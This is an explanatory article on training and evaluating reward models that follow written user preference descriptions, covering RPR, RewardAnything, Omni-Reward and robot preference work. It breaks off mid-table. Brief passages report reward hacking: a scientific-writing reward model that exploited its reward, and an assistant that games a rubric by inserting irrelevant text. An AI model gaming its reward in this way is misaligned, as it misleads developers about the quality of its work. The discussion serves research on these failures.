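Some evidence suggests that reversals help in practice. The researchers trained the same base model on different mixtures of data. One had about 34,000 examples, including RPR, and another had about 40,000, drawn from the Multifaceted Collection, UltraFeedback and a set of GPT-4-written pairs with criteria. The model trained on the smaller mixture did better on all three test sets that neither mixture was drawn from, though the difference was small on two of them. The gap was widest on the Chatbot Arena choices for which GPT-4 had seen the answer before writing the description.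 The instructions for writing those descriptions closely resembled the ones for RPR, so that comparison probably overstates the benefit of RPR.

### Ranked lists in place of pairs

A drawback of RPR's reversals is that every description changes which response is preferred. Some responses are bad under any sensible description, so a reward model needs to learn when the description matters.

*RewardAnything* (2025) attaches its descriptions, called principles, to ranked lists of responses instead of pairs. A list can contain some pairs whose order depends on the principle and others whose order doesn't. Suppose four responses rank A, B, C, D under "Keep it short" and C, B, A, D under "Explain it in detail", where D comes last both times because it gets the facts wrong. The three pairs among A, B and C reverse order between the two principles, and the three pairs that include D stay the same.

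A model that ignores the principles can rank the pairs with D correctly by giving D a very low score, but its average loss on the other three pairs can't go below $\ln 2$. Its overall average loss therefore stays above about 0.347, half the limit for pure reversals. Training pushes the model less strongly to use the principle than pure reversals would, but the model also learns that none of these principles makes a wrong answer preferable.

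Lists are also efficient, because a ranking of $k$ responses contains $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Ranking six responses gives 15. These comparisons are not independent, since misjudging one response can affect all five pairs that include it.

### What the synthetic datasets have in common

| | Omni-RewardData | Multifaceted Collection | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described pairs for training | 69,519 | About 66,000 | About 40,700 |
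| Order of writing | Responses, then description | Description, then responses | Criteria, then responses, then scenarios |
| Who judges each pair | GPT-4o, with three models checking | Nobody, because the label follows from the construction | GPT-4 Turbo, when it filters the items |
| Opposite labels for one pair | Not required | Possible, but unused | Always |
| Main weakness | Invented reasons | Users with an opinion on everything | Unnaturally easy items |

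Pitis and colleagues accepted the last of these weaknesses deliberately, because they wanted labels on which people would agree. The resulting items are "rather 'easy'" to judge once one has the description. In the pineapple item, the economic criterion and the response it favours both contain the words "economic" and "industry". The other criterion mentions nutritional facts and historical data, and its response contains the words "nutritional" and "historically". A program that counted shared word stems would get both labels right without understanding either criterion. The $\ln 2$ argument shows that a successful model must use the description, but the model could do so by matching words.

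The scenarios only partly solve the problem, because some of the words still appear in them. The business-competition scenario includes the phrase "economic benefits", and the nutrition-class scenario includes "nutritional information".

The responses in that item are also odd, because the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay and each response, as printed in the paper, is a single paragraph describing what the essay will cover. A user with either purpose would probably reject both. The filter was supposed to admit only good responses, but GPT-4 Turbo both wrote and checked them, and a model may well fail to detect the kinds of fault it tends to produce.

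RPR also leaves out the disagreement that seems to matter most between real people, which is whether a response should be short or detailed. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues examined, length was the most common cause of disputed labels. RPR's instructions to GPT-4 Turbo were to avoid criteria about the "level of detail" or "simplicity" and not to pair directly opposed categories, such as conciseness and elaboration.

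One argument for this choice is that specific criteria make better training exercises. A model can learn "short" and "long" by counting words, but it has to read the text to judge whether a response "Provides a specific example that is not a cliche". However, a model trained only on specific criteria has had little practice with the requests that users are most likely to make.

GPT-4 also generated the 40 categories. Besides tone and clarity, they include "Crisis Management", "Interdisciplinary Approach" and "Legal and Regulatory Compliance", which seem closer to business consulting topics than to what people complain about in a chatbot's answers. A model working from this list is unlikely to produce the odd, specific preferences that people do have, such as no exclamation marks or recipes that need only one pan.

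Combining the three datasets would only partly solve this, because one family of models wrote the descriptions in all of them. If GPT-4 and closely related models all describe an elderly user's preferences wrongly in the same way, for example, more data from them will repeat the mistake. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single exchanges, and they call for descriptions collected from people.

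Descriptions from people would need filtering too. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria for the *Omni-Reward* test set, and the researchers threw out 23% of the items because the criteria were too vague or too specific. They dropped another 15% because the annotators could not agree on which response was better, even when given the criterion.

### Letting people name their own criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators compare a robot arm's attempts at tasks such as moving a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. They watch recordings of two attempts side by side, type whatever criteria they care about, and pick the better attempt on each. They can also call the two equal, in which case the researchers drop that label.

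Suppose the robot picks up the toast with its gripper in one recording, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The second attempt is better on hygiene and the first is better on plating. An annotator who had to name one overall winner would have to weigh hygiene against plating, and two annotators might well weigh them differently. If annotators judge each criterion separately, the preferred recording changes with the criterion, which gives a preference reversal without anyone having to invent one.

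Annotators compared 295 pairs of toast recordings in this way and made 1,477 judgements, about five per pair. They used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics, such as speed, hygiene and plating quality. The annotators' wording varied much more than their concerns. The task is small and narrow, but it is a useful comparison for the 797,904 values in the Multifaceted Collection.

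Annotators also produced each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because they watched each pair once and judged it on several criteria. At that rate, a pair with five criteria would take roughly 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall preference and give five times as many labels.

The researchers trained the reward model on these judgements, then used it to train the robot in three steps. First, the reward model scored every recording on a chosen set of criteria. Next, the robot's control model learned to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with each recording's scores supplied as text. Finally, an operator asked for high scores, and the robot produced the kind of behaviour that had scored highly in the recordings.

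The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real robot, mostly with 20 attempts per method. These are the success rates beside those of two alternatives:

| Task | Separate criteria | One overall preference | Imitating successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
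| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The overall-preference method received about as many judgements as the separate-criteria method on most tasks, so the number of judgements alone does not explain the gap. Folding shorts was an exception, because collecting as many judgements for it would have cost too much.

The averages overstate the advantage somewhat, because the cube task tests whether an operator can choose one of three bowls at the last moment, and the alternatives cannot receive that choice. Without the cube task, the averages are about 73%, 39% and 40%, which is still a large difference. The toast result is the most convincing, at 14 successes out of 20 against 2. The shorts result, 11 against 6, could easily be luck.

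It is less clear how much of the gain comes from free-form language. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers set the criteria in advance for three of the four tasks, and only the toast annotators wrote their own. (The paper is inconsistent about the shorts task. It also says those annotators wrote their own criteria, and moved from whether the shorts were folded at all to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved.) The experiments therefore support judging one criterion at a time more strongly than they support letting people choose the words. In two further tasks, run in simulation, the reward model had a separate output for each criterion instead of reading text.

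The robot is also less flexible than the reward model, because its control model works only with the criteria it was trained on. If someone wanted the toast placed butter side up, they could write that down and the reward model could score recordings on it, although the score might be unreliable because the criterion is unfamiliar. The robot would need further training before it could act on the request.

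## How a reward model is trained to use the description

Researchers train two main kinds of reward model on described pairs. A *scalar reward model* reads the description, the prompt and one response, and outputs a number. A *generative reward model* writes a judgement of the responses before giving a verdict or scores. *Omni-Reward* presents one of each.

### Scoring one response at a time

The scalar version keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds the description $c$ to the input:

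$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(c, x, y_w) - r(c, x, y_l)\big)$$

Which response counts as the winner $y_w$ now depends on the description $c$. *Omni-Reward* supplies $c$ as an optional system message, so pairs without a description use the same formula with $c$ left empty.

The project's scalar model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, started as MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio. Its vision and audio encoders turn pictures and sound into numbers that a language model can process. The researchers froze both encoders, leaving their parameters unchanged, and trained only the language model's decoder and a score head, the layer that outputs the final number. Training made two passes over the roughly 317,000 pairs. Since the description is text, the decoder has to learn to use it. Freezing the encoders saves computation, but it could limit what the model can judge. For example,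 if the audio encoder drops a faint background hum from a recording, the decoder can't lower the score for that hum when the description asks for silence.

The architecture treats the description like any other text in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the Multifaceted Collection, they put the system message, which contains the description, and the instruction one line apart, between the same two markers. The model has to learn from the labels to use the system message to judge responses to the instruction.

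Suppose a partly trained model scores the 53-word and 356-word answers about the gold or silver necklace as follows (the scores are invented):

| Description | Short answer | Long answer | Gap in favour of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it short" | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| "Explain it in detail" | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.913 |

The model prefers the short answer both times, though less strongly under the second description. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1 - \sigma(\text{gap}))$, which is −0.12 in the first row and −0.60 in the second. Training therefore pushes on the gap about five times as hard in the case the model gets wrong. As with the reversals in RPR, the model can lower both losses only by relying more on the description.

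This design is still in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes a Bradley-Terry model that scores each response given the query and a user profile, with or without an added summary of the user's tastes.

### Scores without a common zero

Like the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, this loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged. Here the constant can be different for each description. The training labels can't determine these constants, which depend instead on the model's starting parameters and the details of training.

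Scores under different descriptions have no common zero, so they can't be compared to determine which user an answer suits better. In the table, the short answer scores 1.2 under "Keep it short" and 0.5 under "Explain it in detail", which makes it appear to suit the first user better. Adding 10 to both scores in the second row gives 10.5 and 10.1 and leaves the loss exactly the same, but the short answer then appears to suit the second user far better.

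The lack of a common zero does no harm when a developer only compares responses to one prompt under one description. Reinforcement learning can also work without one. According to a prompt printed in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), two graders need to agree only on *advantage*, meaning how an answer compares with the alternatives, not on the absolute reward. A common zero does matter if a developer applies one cutoff to every user, for example by sending any answer that scores below zero to a human reviewer. For some users, nearly every answer might then fall below the cutoff, whatever its quality.

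The training data could determine the constants only if it included comparisons *across* descriptions, such as whether a short answer pleases a hurried user more than a long answer pleases a curious one. The three datasets described earlier have no such comparisons, and it isn't clear who could supply them.

If the gap is 3 under one description and 1 under another, the label is easier to predict under the first, but the first user doesn't necessarily care more.

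When a developer averages a response's scores over several criteria, criteria with wide gaps between responses can outweigh the rest. The constants cancel because they add the same amount to every response's average. Suppose response A beats response B by 4 on tone and loses by 1 on both length and accuracy. A's average is about 0.67 higher, although it loses on two of the three criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares ways of transforming each criterion's scores before averaging them. One method first reduces the scores to wins, ties and losses between pairs of responses. This prevents a criterion from dominating merely because its scores are spread out, but it also discards any real information in the size of the gaps.

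### Judging in writing before giving a verdict

The project's generative model, Omni-RewardModel-R1, reads the description, the prompt and both responses together. It writes a critique and then names the better response. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, and used only 10,000 pairs, about 3% of their data.

The labels show which verdict is right but include no critiques to imitate, and the researchers chose not to copy any from a larger model. They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from comparisons among its own attempts:

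1. The model writes several judgements of the same pair. Omni-RewardModel-R1 wrote six.
2. Each judgement receives a reward that depends on whether its verdict matches the label, for example 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward $R_i$ lies from the group's average, usually in standard deviations: $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{sd}$. This is the advantage.
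4. It makes the wording of the above-average judgements more likely and that of the below-average ones less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference version of the model.

If four of the six verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each right verdict gets an advantage of about +0.71 and each wrong one about −1.41. If all six are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. For a pair that the model judges correctly 95% of the time, this happens in about 74% of groups. Easy synthetic pairs, like many of those in RPR, would therefore soon stop being useful for this kind of training.

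The reward in step 2 depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict gets the same reward whether the argument for it is good or bad. A random guess between two responses is also right half the time. Over thousands of pairs, training should still favour reasoning that leads to correct verdicts more often than guessing does. But the written critique may not accurately explain why the model chose that response.

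A critique can also be persuasive and wrong. In one *Omni-Reward* test item, the description asks for symmetrical facial features in a portrait of an owl-like character. GPT-4o, acting as a generative reward model, discusses the spacing of the eyes, the beak as a central axis and the feathers around the face, then picks the portrait that the annotators rejected. A reader can at least check the critique's claims against the picture, which wouldn't be possible with only a score of 0.3 from a scalar model.

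In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one component writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria, from the prompt alone. A judge then reads the rubric and both responses, reasons in writing and gives a verdict, receiving a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct. The rubric contains only what the prompt reveals about the user, but in principle the user's own description could replace it. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses supervised training, then reinforcement learning, and finally training on difficult negative examples.

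*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward model that reads written criteria. Early versions exploited the training reward by writing outputs that dealt only with the scoring criteria, so the researchers added a length penalty to discourage this. They also added a second stage of training, in which the model sees its earlier reasoning without the score, rereads the query and the criteria, and scores again. The model gets the highest reward for correcting a mistake and a heavy penalty for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. This gives it a direct incentive to recheck the criteria, though the reward still depends on the score and not on the quality of the argument.

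### Ranking a whole list at once

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model to judge a list of responses together. The model reads a principle, a prompt and the list, reasons briefly, scores each response from 1 to 5, and ranks the responses from best to worst. The ranking breaks ties between responses with the same score.

In one example, the principle asks for gentle teasing, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. A sober refusal scores 1 because it has no humour. A playful reply that ends by advising against theft scores 5, and a joking refusal with legal alternatives scores 4. A third playful reply scores only 2 because it lists tools for the theft. The reward model's standing instructions put the principle above ordinary preferences but rule out endorsing harmful content, so the description does not fully determine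 the scores.

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and used GRPO with 20 judgements for each of about 4,000 lists. A ranked list allows a more detailed reward than "right" or "wrong". Format accounts for 15% of it, including whether the model reasons, scores every response and gives an order that agrees with its scores. The other 85% measures agreement with a reference judgement, which the researchers had built from the scores and rankings of four large language models. This part has four components:

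- **Reversed pairs.** If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses costs more than swapping the last two.
- **Spread of scores.** The scores should have a similar average and variance to the reference scores.
- **Near misses.** A score close to the reference earns partial credit.
- **Order.** The ranking should match the reference overall, and especially at the top.

A model therefore receives a higher reward for getting most of the list right than for getting it all wrong, and 20 judgements of the same list will rarely all receive the same reward.

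The reference scores also partly solve the problem of the missing zero for this model. Adding 1 to every score would leave the order unchanged but lower the reward, because the scores would no longer match the reference. The scale is also defined, with 1 for a response that contradicts the principle and 5 for one that follows it perfectly. But it measures how well a response follows the principle, not how much the user benefits. A 5 is easier to earn under "Use complete sentences" than under "Make me laugh", so averaging these scores over users would still not measure their satisfaction on a common scale.

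Yu and colleagues changed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. On their own test, the full model agreed with the reference order on 81.9% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before training. Training on pairs instead of lists gave 73.2%. Replacing GRPO with supervised training on the same data gave 62.3%, which is lower than before training. The researchers suggest that the supervised model memorised its examples. It may also have learned to skip the reasoning, because the data contain scores and rankings but no arguments. Skipping the reasoning seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the full model still reached 73.9% with its reasoning turned off. The results support GRPO over this particular form of supervised training, for one base model.

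Lists also take up space in the model's input, which the published training settings limit to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The principle, the prompt and every response must fit within that limit. Four answers as long as the 356-word one about the necklace would nearly fill it.

### Using the trained reward model

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is *best-of-N selection*. The assistant writes $N$ answers, the reward model uses the user's description to score each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Neither model needs further training. Lee and colleagues did this with $N = 64$ and used a single reward model for all of their system messages.

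Selection can only find an answer the assistant has already written. If a fraction $f$ of the assistant's answers would suit the user, the chance that at least one of $N$ does is $1 - (1 - f)^N$. With 64 answers, this is 96% when $f$ is 5% but only 47% when $f$ is 1%. So it helps to show the assistant the description too, as Lee and colleagues did, because this should raise $f$. A larger $N$ also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake, so the top-scoring answer may be the one it overrates most rather than the best one.

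Writing 64 answers to every question is expensive. The alternative is to train the assistant with the reward model's scores, so that it writes suitable answers at the first attempt. The assistant has to see the same description as the reward model during this training. Return to the population in which 60% of users want short answers, and suppose that a reward model favours the short answer by 3 under "Keep it short" and the detailed one by 3 under "Explain it in detail". An assistant that can't see the descriptions can only learn from the average gap, which is

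$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6$$

in favour of the short answer. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.1$ from the earlier example and equal starting odds, the best-scoring policy gives the short answer with odds of $e^{0.6/0.1}$, or about 403 to 1. The reward model ranks the answers correctly for every user, and 40% of them still almost never get the answer they want.

A developer who wants the same behaviour for everyone can leave the description out of the assistant's prompt. Yu and colleagues did this in a case study with one written safety principle, that an assistant should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives when refusing. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with their reward model as the only source of reward and no preference labels. The trained assistant wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original. With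 this method, a developer doesn't need to collect new preference data but has to train the assistant again if the principle changes.

*Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) describes training with criteria that differ between users. A language model scores how well an answer covers each aspect that matters to the user, giving 0, 1 or 2 points per aspect. The system rescales these points to between 0 and 1, averages them, and uses the result as the reward in group-relative training of the assistant. An answer with 2, 1 and 0 points on three aspects gets a reward of 0.5.

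A developer can also train the assistant without a reward model. Lee and colleagues did this for one version of their assistant, using direct preference optimisation to train it directly on the described preference pairs. The developer then has no scorer for selecting responses or for reuse with another assistant.

### Breaking the description into criteria

Many of the 2026 designs split the request into short criteria, judge the response on each one separately and add up the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, like the one over fixed attributes, except that the criteria are free text and can change with every prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model writes the criteria and gives each a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and a judge marks the response "yes",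 "part" or "no" on each one. The model is told to write criteria that still distinguish between good responses once they meet most of the explicit requirements.

Marking two responses on each criterion separately preserves more information than only picking a winner. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the winner can be worked out from the marks, but not the reverse.

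The final sum discards some of that information again. Suppose a user's criteria for the necklace answer are "Under 60 words" (weight 3), "Recommends one metal" (weight 2) and "Mentions allergies" (weight 1). A short answer that meets only the first criterion gets 3 points, and so does a long answer that meets only the other two. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summed points for this reason and note that more criteria require more calls to the judge. Their alternative, borrowed from the statistics of exam marking, treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about one underlying quality and selects which criteria to check. This assumes that meeting any criterion is a sign of higher quality. That's reasonable for a medical answer, where most criteria concern correctness or completeness, but less so for personal taste,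 since a joke can make an answer better for one user without being a sign of anything else.

In most of these designs, the criteria stay fixed while the judge works. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward agent for data science that can revise the rubrics it receives. The agent judges long sequences of actions and the files they produce, which a rubric written in advance may not fully anticipate. Letting an agent revise a description of a user's preferences would be risky, because it might remove an unusual request that the user meant.

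### Comparing the designs

| Design | Calls to score ten responses | What a person can read | Can the order of responses matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 10, with no text to write | A number | No |
| Generative, in pairs | 45 | A critique of each pair | Yes |
| Generative, as a list | 1 | One judgement of the whole list | Yes |
| Five separate criteria | Up to 50 | A verdict on each criterion | No, if the judge sees one response at a time |

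A scalar model needs the least compute for large numbers of responses because it generates no text. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 64 responses make 2,016 pairs and each comparison may need a long written argument. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) includes a pairwise judge that avoids this by running a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among 64 responses in 63 comparisons. Finding the winner is enough for best-of-N selection, but GRPO needs a reward for every response, and a tournament gives little information about the ones that lose early.

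Comparing two responses can be more accurate than scoring each separately. In *Omni-Reward*, six general-purpose models lost between 18 and 29 percentage points of accuracy when they scored responses one at a time. Coarse scores may explain part of this, since two responses that both get 4 out of 5 are tied. The result doesn't apply to trained scalar models, which output finer-grained numbers. The project's scalar model scored about five points higher than its generative one on the project's own test. But the scalar model had about 30 times as much training data and a different base model, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

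Pairwise judges can favour whichever response comes first. To guard against this, *RLBFF* (2025) tests judges on each pair in both orders and counts a judge as correct only if it picks the right response both times. A judge that always picks the first response would score 0% on this test, compared with 50% on a balanced test that shows each pair in only one order. Yu and colleagues' software hides the names of the responses and shuffles them before judging. Shuffling keeps a bias towards one position from always helping the same response, but a single judgement can still depend on the order.

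It is less clear that readable criteria prevent an assistant from learning to exploit the reward. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that an opaque Bradley-Terry score is inherently prone to such exploitation and that a reward built from explicit criteria is more transparent. Transparency helps a developer notice the problem, but the survey on rubric-guided training reports that an assistant can also exploit written criteria by overfitting to a brittle rubric. For example, an assistant rewarded for "Mentions allergies" could add an irrelevant sentence about allergies to every answer, and a judge that applied the criterion literally would reward it.

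All of these designs also depend on the description's wording. "Keep it short", "Be brief" and "No long answers, please" should produce nearly the same ranking, but neither the pairwise loss nor the GRPO reward requires this unless the training data include such paraphrases. Yu and colleagues leave sensitivity to small wording changes and to deliberately manipulated principles for future work.

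## Whether reward models obey the description

A reward model can score well on pairs that come with a description of the user's preferences without using the descriptions at all. Suppose that in 75% of a test's pairs, the description favours the response that most people would have picked anyway. A model that always picks the popular response scores 75%, and so does a model that uses every description but misjudges a random quarter of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, where the user prefers the less popular response, the first model is always wrong, while the second is right about three-quarters of the time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model follows the descriptions, unless the model is also tested with them removed.

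### A test with descriptions written by people

Omni-RewardBench, the test set from *Omni-Reward*, has 3,725 examples in nine tasks, each a pair of responses with a description of what the user prefers. In four tasks, the responses are text answers to a text-only question or to a question about an image, a video or a sound recording. In the other five, they are images, videos, sounds, 3D objects or edited pictures. A typical description is about 15 words long. Many pairs have several descriptions, 2.7 on average in the text task and 7.6 in image generation, but the procedure does not require any of them to reverse the ranking.

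Three annotators, all authors of the paper, wrote the descriptions and labelled the pairs independently. After they had discarded the items they disputed, the paper gives their agreement as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. This measure is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 0.701 means about 30% as much disagreement as chance would produce. The usual rule of thumb asks for 0.8 and accepts 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so the labels are usable but not especially clean, and some apparent disobedience will be a label that another careful reader would dispute.

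The paper argues that explicit criteria leave little room for the annotators' own backgrounds to matter. That is convincing for a criterion like "avoid suggesting any illegal actions", but less so for one about whether the first stanza of a poem vividly describes two cats in a photograph. The annotation guidelines also required annotators to examine both responses before writing their descriptions, so the descriptions tend to name a feature that distinguishes the two responses, as GPT-4o's did in the training data.

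Annotators could also label the two responses a tie under the description. This makes the test harder and penalises some arguably correct behaviour. If the description concerns only punctuation and both responses are well punctuated, the label is a tie, even if one response is full of factual errors. Under Pitis and colleagues' account of partial descriptions, a reward model should then fall back on its default and pick the accurate response, which Omni-RewardBench would mark as wrong.

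These are the main scores, in per cent:

| Model | Overall, ties allowed | Overall, ties excluded | Tasks attempted | Same seven tasks, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.54 | 76.66 | 7 | 66.54 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 65.36 | 73.68 | 9 | 64.81 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 65.12 | 75.27 | 7 | 65.12 |
| GPT-4o | 64.62 | 73.13 | 9 | 67.76 |
| Omni-RewardModel-R1 | 60.18 | 69.71 | 7 | 60.18 |
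| MiniCPM-o-2.6, the base of the BT model | 46.67 | 62.18 | 9 | 48.24 |

The last column averages the published task scores. It matters because the official overall score averages only the tasks that a model can attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads the official ranking without having judged any audio, but GPT-4o scores higher on the seven tasks that all six models attempted.

Training raised the scalar model's accuracy from 46.67% to 65.36%, but the gain falls from 18.7 points to 11.5 when ties are excluded. On audio generation, the base model's accuracy is 54.80% without ties and 21.90% with them, probably because it often predicts ties where the annotators had a preference. The scalar model never outputs a tie. The researchers count its result as a tie when its two scores are close enough, using the cutoff that maximises its accuracy on the test. The generative models' results aren't tuned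 this way, so accuracy without ties is the fairer comparison between the two kinds of model.

Writing a critique before giving a verdict helped the weaker generative models but did little for the stronger ones, and in some cases made them slightly worse.

### Removing the described pairs

An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributed. The researchers retrained the scalar model on the 247,863 ordinary pairs alone, leaving out all 69,519 described ones. With ties allowed, the results were:

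| Task | Untrained base | Ordinary pairs only | All pairs | Gain from adding described pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 61.39 | 54.92 | 75.30 | +20.38 |
| Questions about audio | 60.50 | 55.74 | 70.59 | +14.85 |
| Questions about images | 51.89 | 49.80 | 60.23 | +10.43 |
| Image editing | 39.30 | 53.71 | 58.95 | +5.24 |
| Questions about video | 60.95 | 64.79 | 68.85 | +4.06 |
| Video generation | 39.70 | 61.06 | 64.08 | +3.02 |
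| 3D generation | 37.09 | 64.90 | 67.88 | +2.98 |
| Audio generation | 21.90 | 64.00 | 63.99 | −0.01 |
| Image generation | 47.35 | 59.14 | 58.35 | −0.79 |
| Overall | 46.67 | 58.67 | 65.36 | +6.69 |

After training on a quarter of a million ordinary preference pairs, the model scored 6.69 points lower than its base model overall and 20 points lower when judging text by a stated criterion. It also did worse than the base model with ties excluded, scoring 62.30% against 74.04%, while the full model scored 85.79%.

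One explanation is that training on ordinary pairs teaches the model to ignore descriptions. The space for the description is empty in those pairs, so the model learns a default ranking and never has to adjust it. At test time it is given descriptions, which its reward training never included. The comparison with the base model is not exact, however, because the base model gives its judgement in writing and the trained versions output scores.

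The ablated model was also trained on 22% fewer pairs in total, and a third fewer text pairs, so in principle it might have done worse just because it had less data.

Another run makes this unlikely as the main explanation for the drop on text. The researchers trained a separate model on only the text data, about 74,000 pairs including the 24,277 described ones. It scored 74.30% on text, close to the full model's 75.30%, with less than a third as many pairs as the ablated model had. Interference from the image and video data can't explain the drop either, since the full model also trained on those data. The extra text pairs may still have helped for some reason unrelated to their descriptions. A cleaner control would keep the 69,519 pairs, delete their descriptions and restore the labels from the original datasets.

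The ability to follow a description seems to carry over between some tasks and not others. A model trained only on pairs about images, where the responses are text, scored 74.54% on plain text. A model trained only on generated images and videos scored 52.28%, although about a fifth of its pairs had descriptions. Learning to apply "warm colours" to a picture apparently doesn't teach a model to apply "plain language" to a paragraph. But that model also saw no text responses in its reward training, so it may have lost some general ability to judge text.

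### Why image generation barely changes

Removing the 17,064 described pairs for image generation from the full training data changed the score by 0.79 points, which is well within chance for 509 test pairs. This could mean that the model never learned to obey descriptions for image generation, or that it can score well on this task without obeying them.

Some other models' scores suggest the latter. HPSv2, a scoring function trained on general preferences between generated images, has the highest score on image generation, 63.85% with ties allowed. On text, which its training did not prepare it for, it scores 49.18% with ties excluded, about the same as chance. UnifiedReward, another reward model trained without Omni-RewardData, scores highest on video generation, at 70.32%. Judging general quality seems to help a lot on these tasks, since a badly drawn owl is probably worse than a well-drawn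 one on symmetry, lighting and most other criteria an annotator might name.

The text task may differ because its responses come from fairly capable language models and vary in ways that matter to some readers and not others. Whatever the reason, the 6.69-point average combines tasks that require a model to read the description with tasks that mostly don't, so it almost certainly underestimates how much described pairs help a user with particular tastes.

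### Descriptions that contradict the model's own choice

*Omni-Reward* includes one test that comes much closer to isolating whether a model obeys the description. The researchers first had each model choose between the two responses in a pair without a description. They then split the pairs by whether that choice was already correct under the description or needed to change, gave the model the descriptions, and measured its accuracy on each group.

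Accuracy in the contradicted group was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These drops are probably percentage points, though the paper prints them with a per cent sign and doesn't give the accuracies beside them.

A drop of that size can disappear into an ordinary average. If $A$ is the overall accuracy, $s$ the share of contradicted pairs and $g$ the gap between the groups, then

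$$\text{accuracy on contradicted pairs} = A - (1 - s)\,g$$

GPT-4o-mini's overall score with ties excluded was 74.42%. Suppose, for illustration, that the description contradicted the model's own choice on a quarter of the pairs. The model would then be right on 81.0% of the pairs where it agreed with the description and on 54.7% of those where it didn't, which is barely better than guessing. If the share $s$ of contradicted pairs were 40%, the second figure would rise to 58.6%. A developer who looked only at the overall score would not see this gap.

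Failure to follow the description explains only part of the gap. The contradicted pairs are by construction ones that the model got wrong without a description, and some of them will be hard for it for other reasons. If it can't detect a flaw in a video, it may still pick the wrong video when it interprets the description correctly.

One printed example shows how a model can depart from the description. The user wants the coffee in a picture replaced with beer, and according to the description, the beer should be easy to recognise, with its foam and colour visible. GPT-4o judges that both edited pictures satisfy this, then rejects the one the annotators preferred because it has several glasses and an altered cupcake. These are reasonable objections to an edit, but they are unrelated to the description.

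### Pairs that are impossible to judge without the description

Another way to test obedience is to build the test so that a model with no description can only guess. The RPR test set does this, since every pair has one description favouring each response. Pitis and colleagues also built such a test from Multifaceted Bench, the test set that accompanies the Multifaceted Collection, by pairing responses written for different system messages. Without a description, nearly every model they tried scored between 49% and 53% on both. (One reached 57% on Multifaceted Bench.) With a description, accuracy was as follows:

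| Reward model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral reward model (7B), before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model, after fine-tuning on RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

So the models do use descriptions, even the models that weren't specially trained to. They do worse when they have to work out from a scenario which features matter. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the scenarios, scored 15 points lower on them than on the criteria.

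Fine-tuning on reversals raised a 7-billion-parameter model from about the level of GPT-4 Turbo to well above it. The RPR columns overstate the fine-tuned model's ability because its training and test items came from the same process and share vocabulary. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence because other researchers wrote it in a different format, though the two datasets are not fully independent, since GPT-4 Turbo was used to make both. Fine-tuning on RPR still cut the error rate on Multifaceted Bench by a third, from 32.1% to 21.3%. Some of the remaining errors may be bad labels, because nobody compared the two responses when building these Multifaceted Bench pairs.

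The effect of one profile for all prompts is also informative. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the RPR test pairs according to each of five invented user profiles, and compared the fine-tuned model's choices with and without the profile:

| Profile | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 80.8% |
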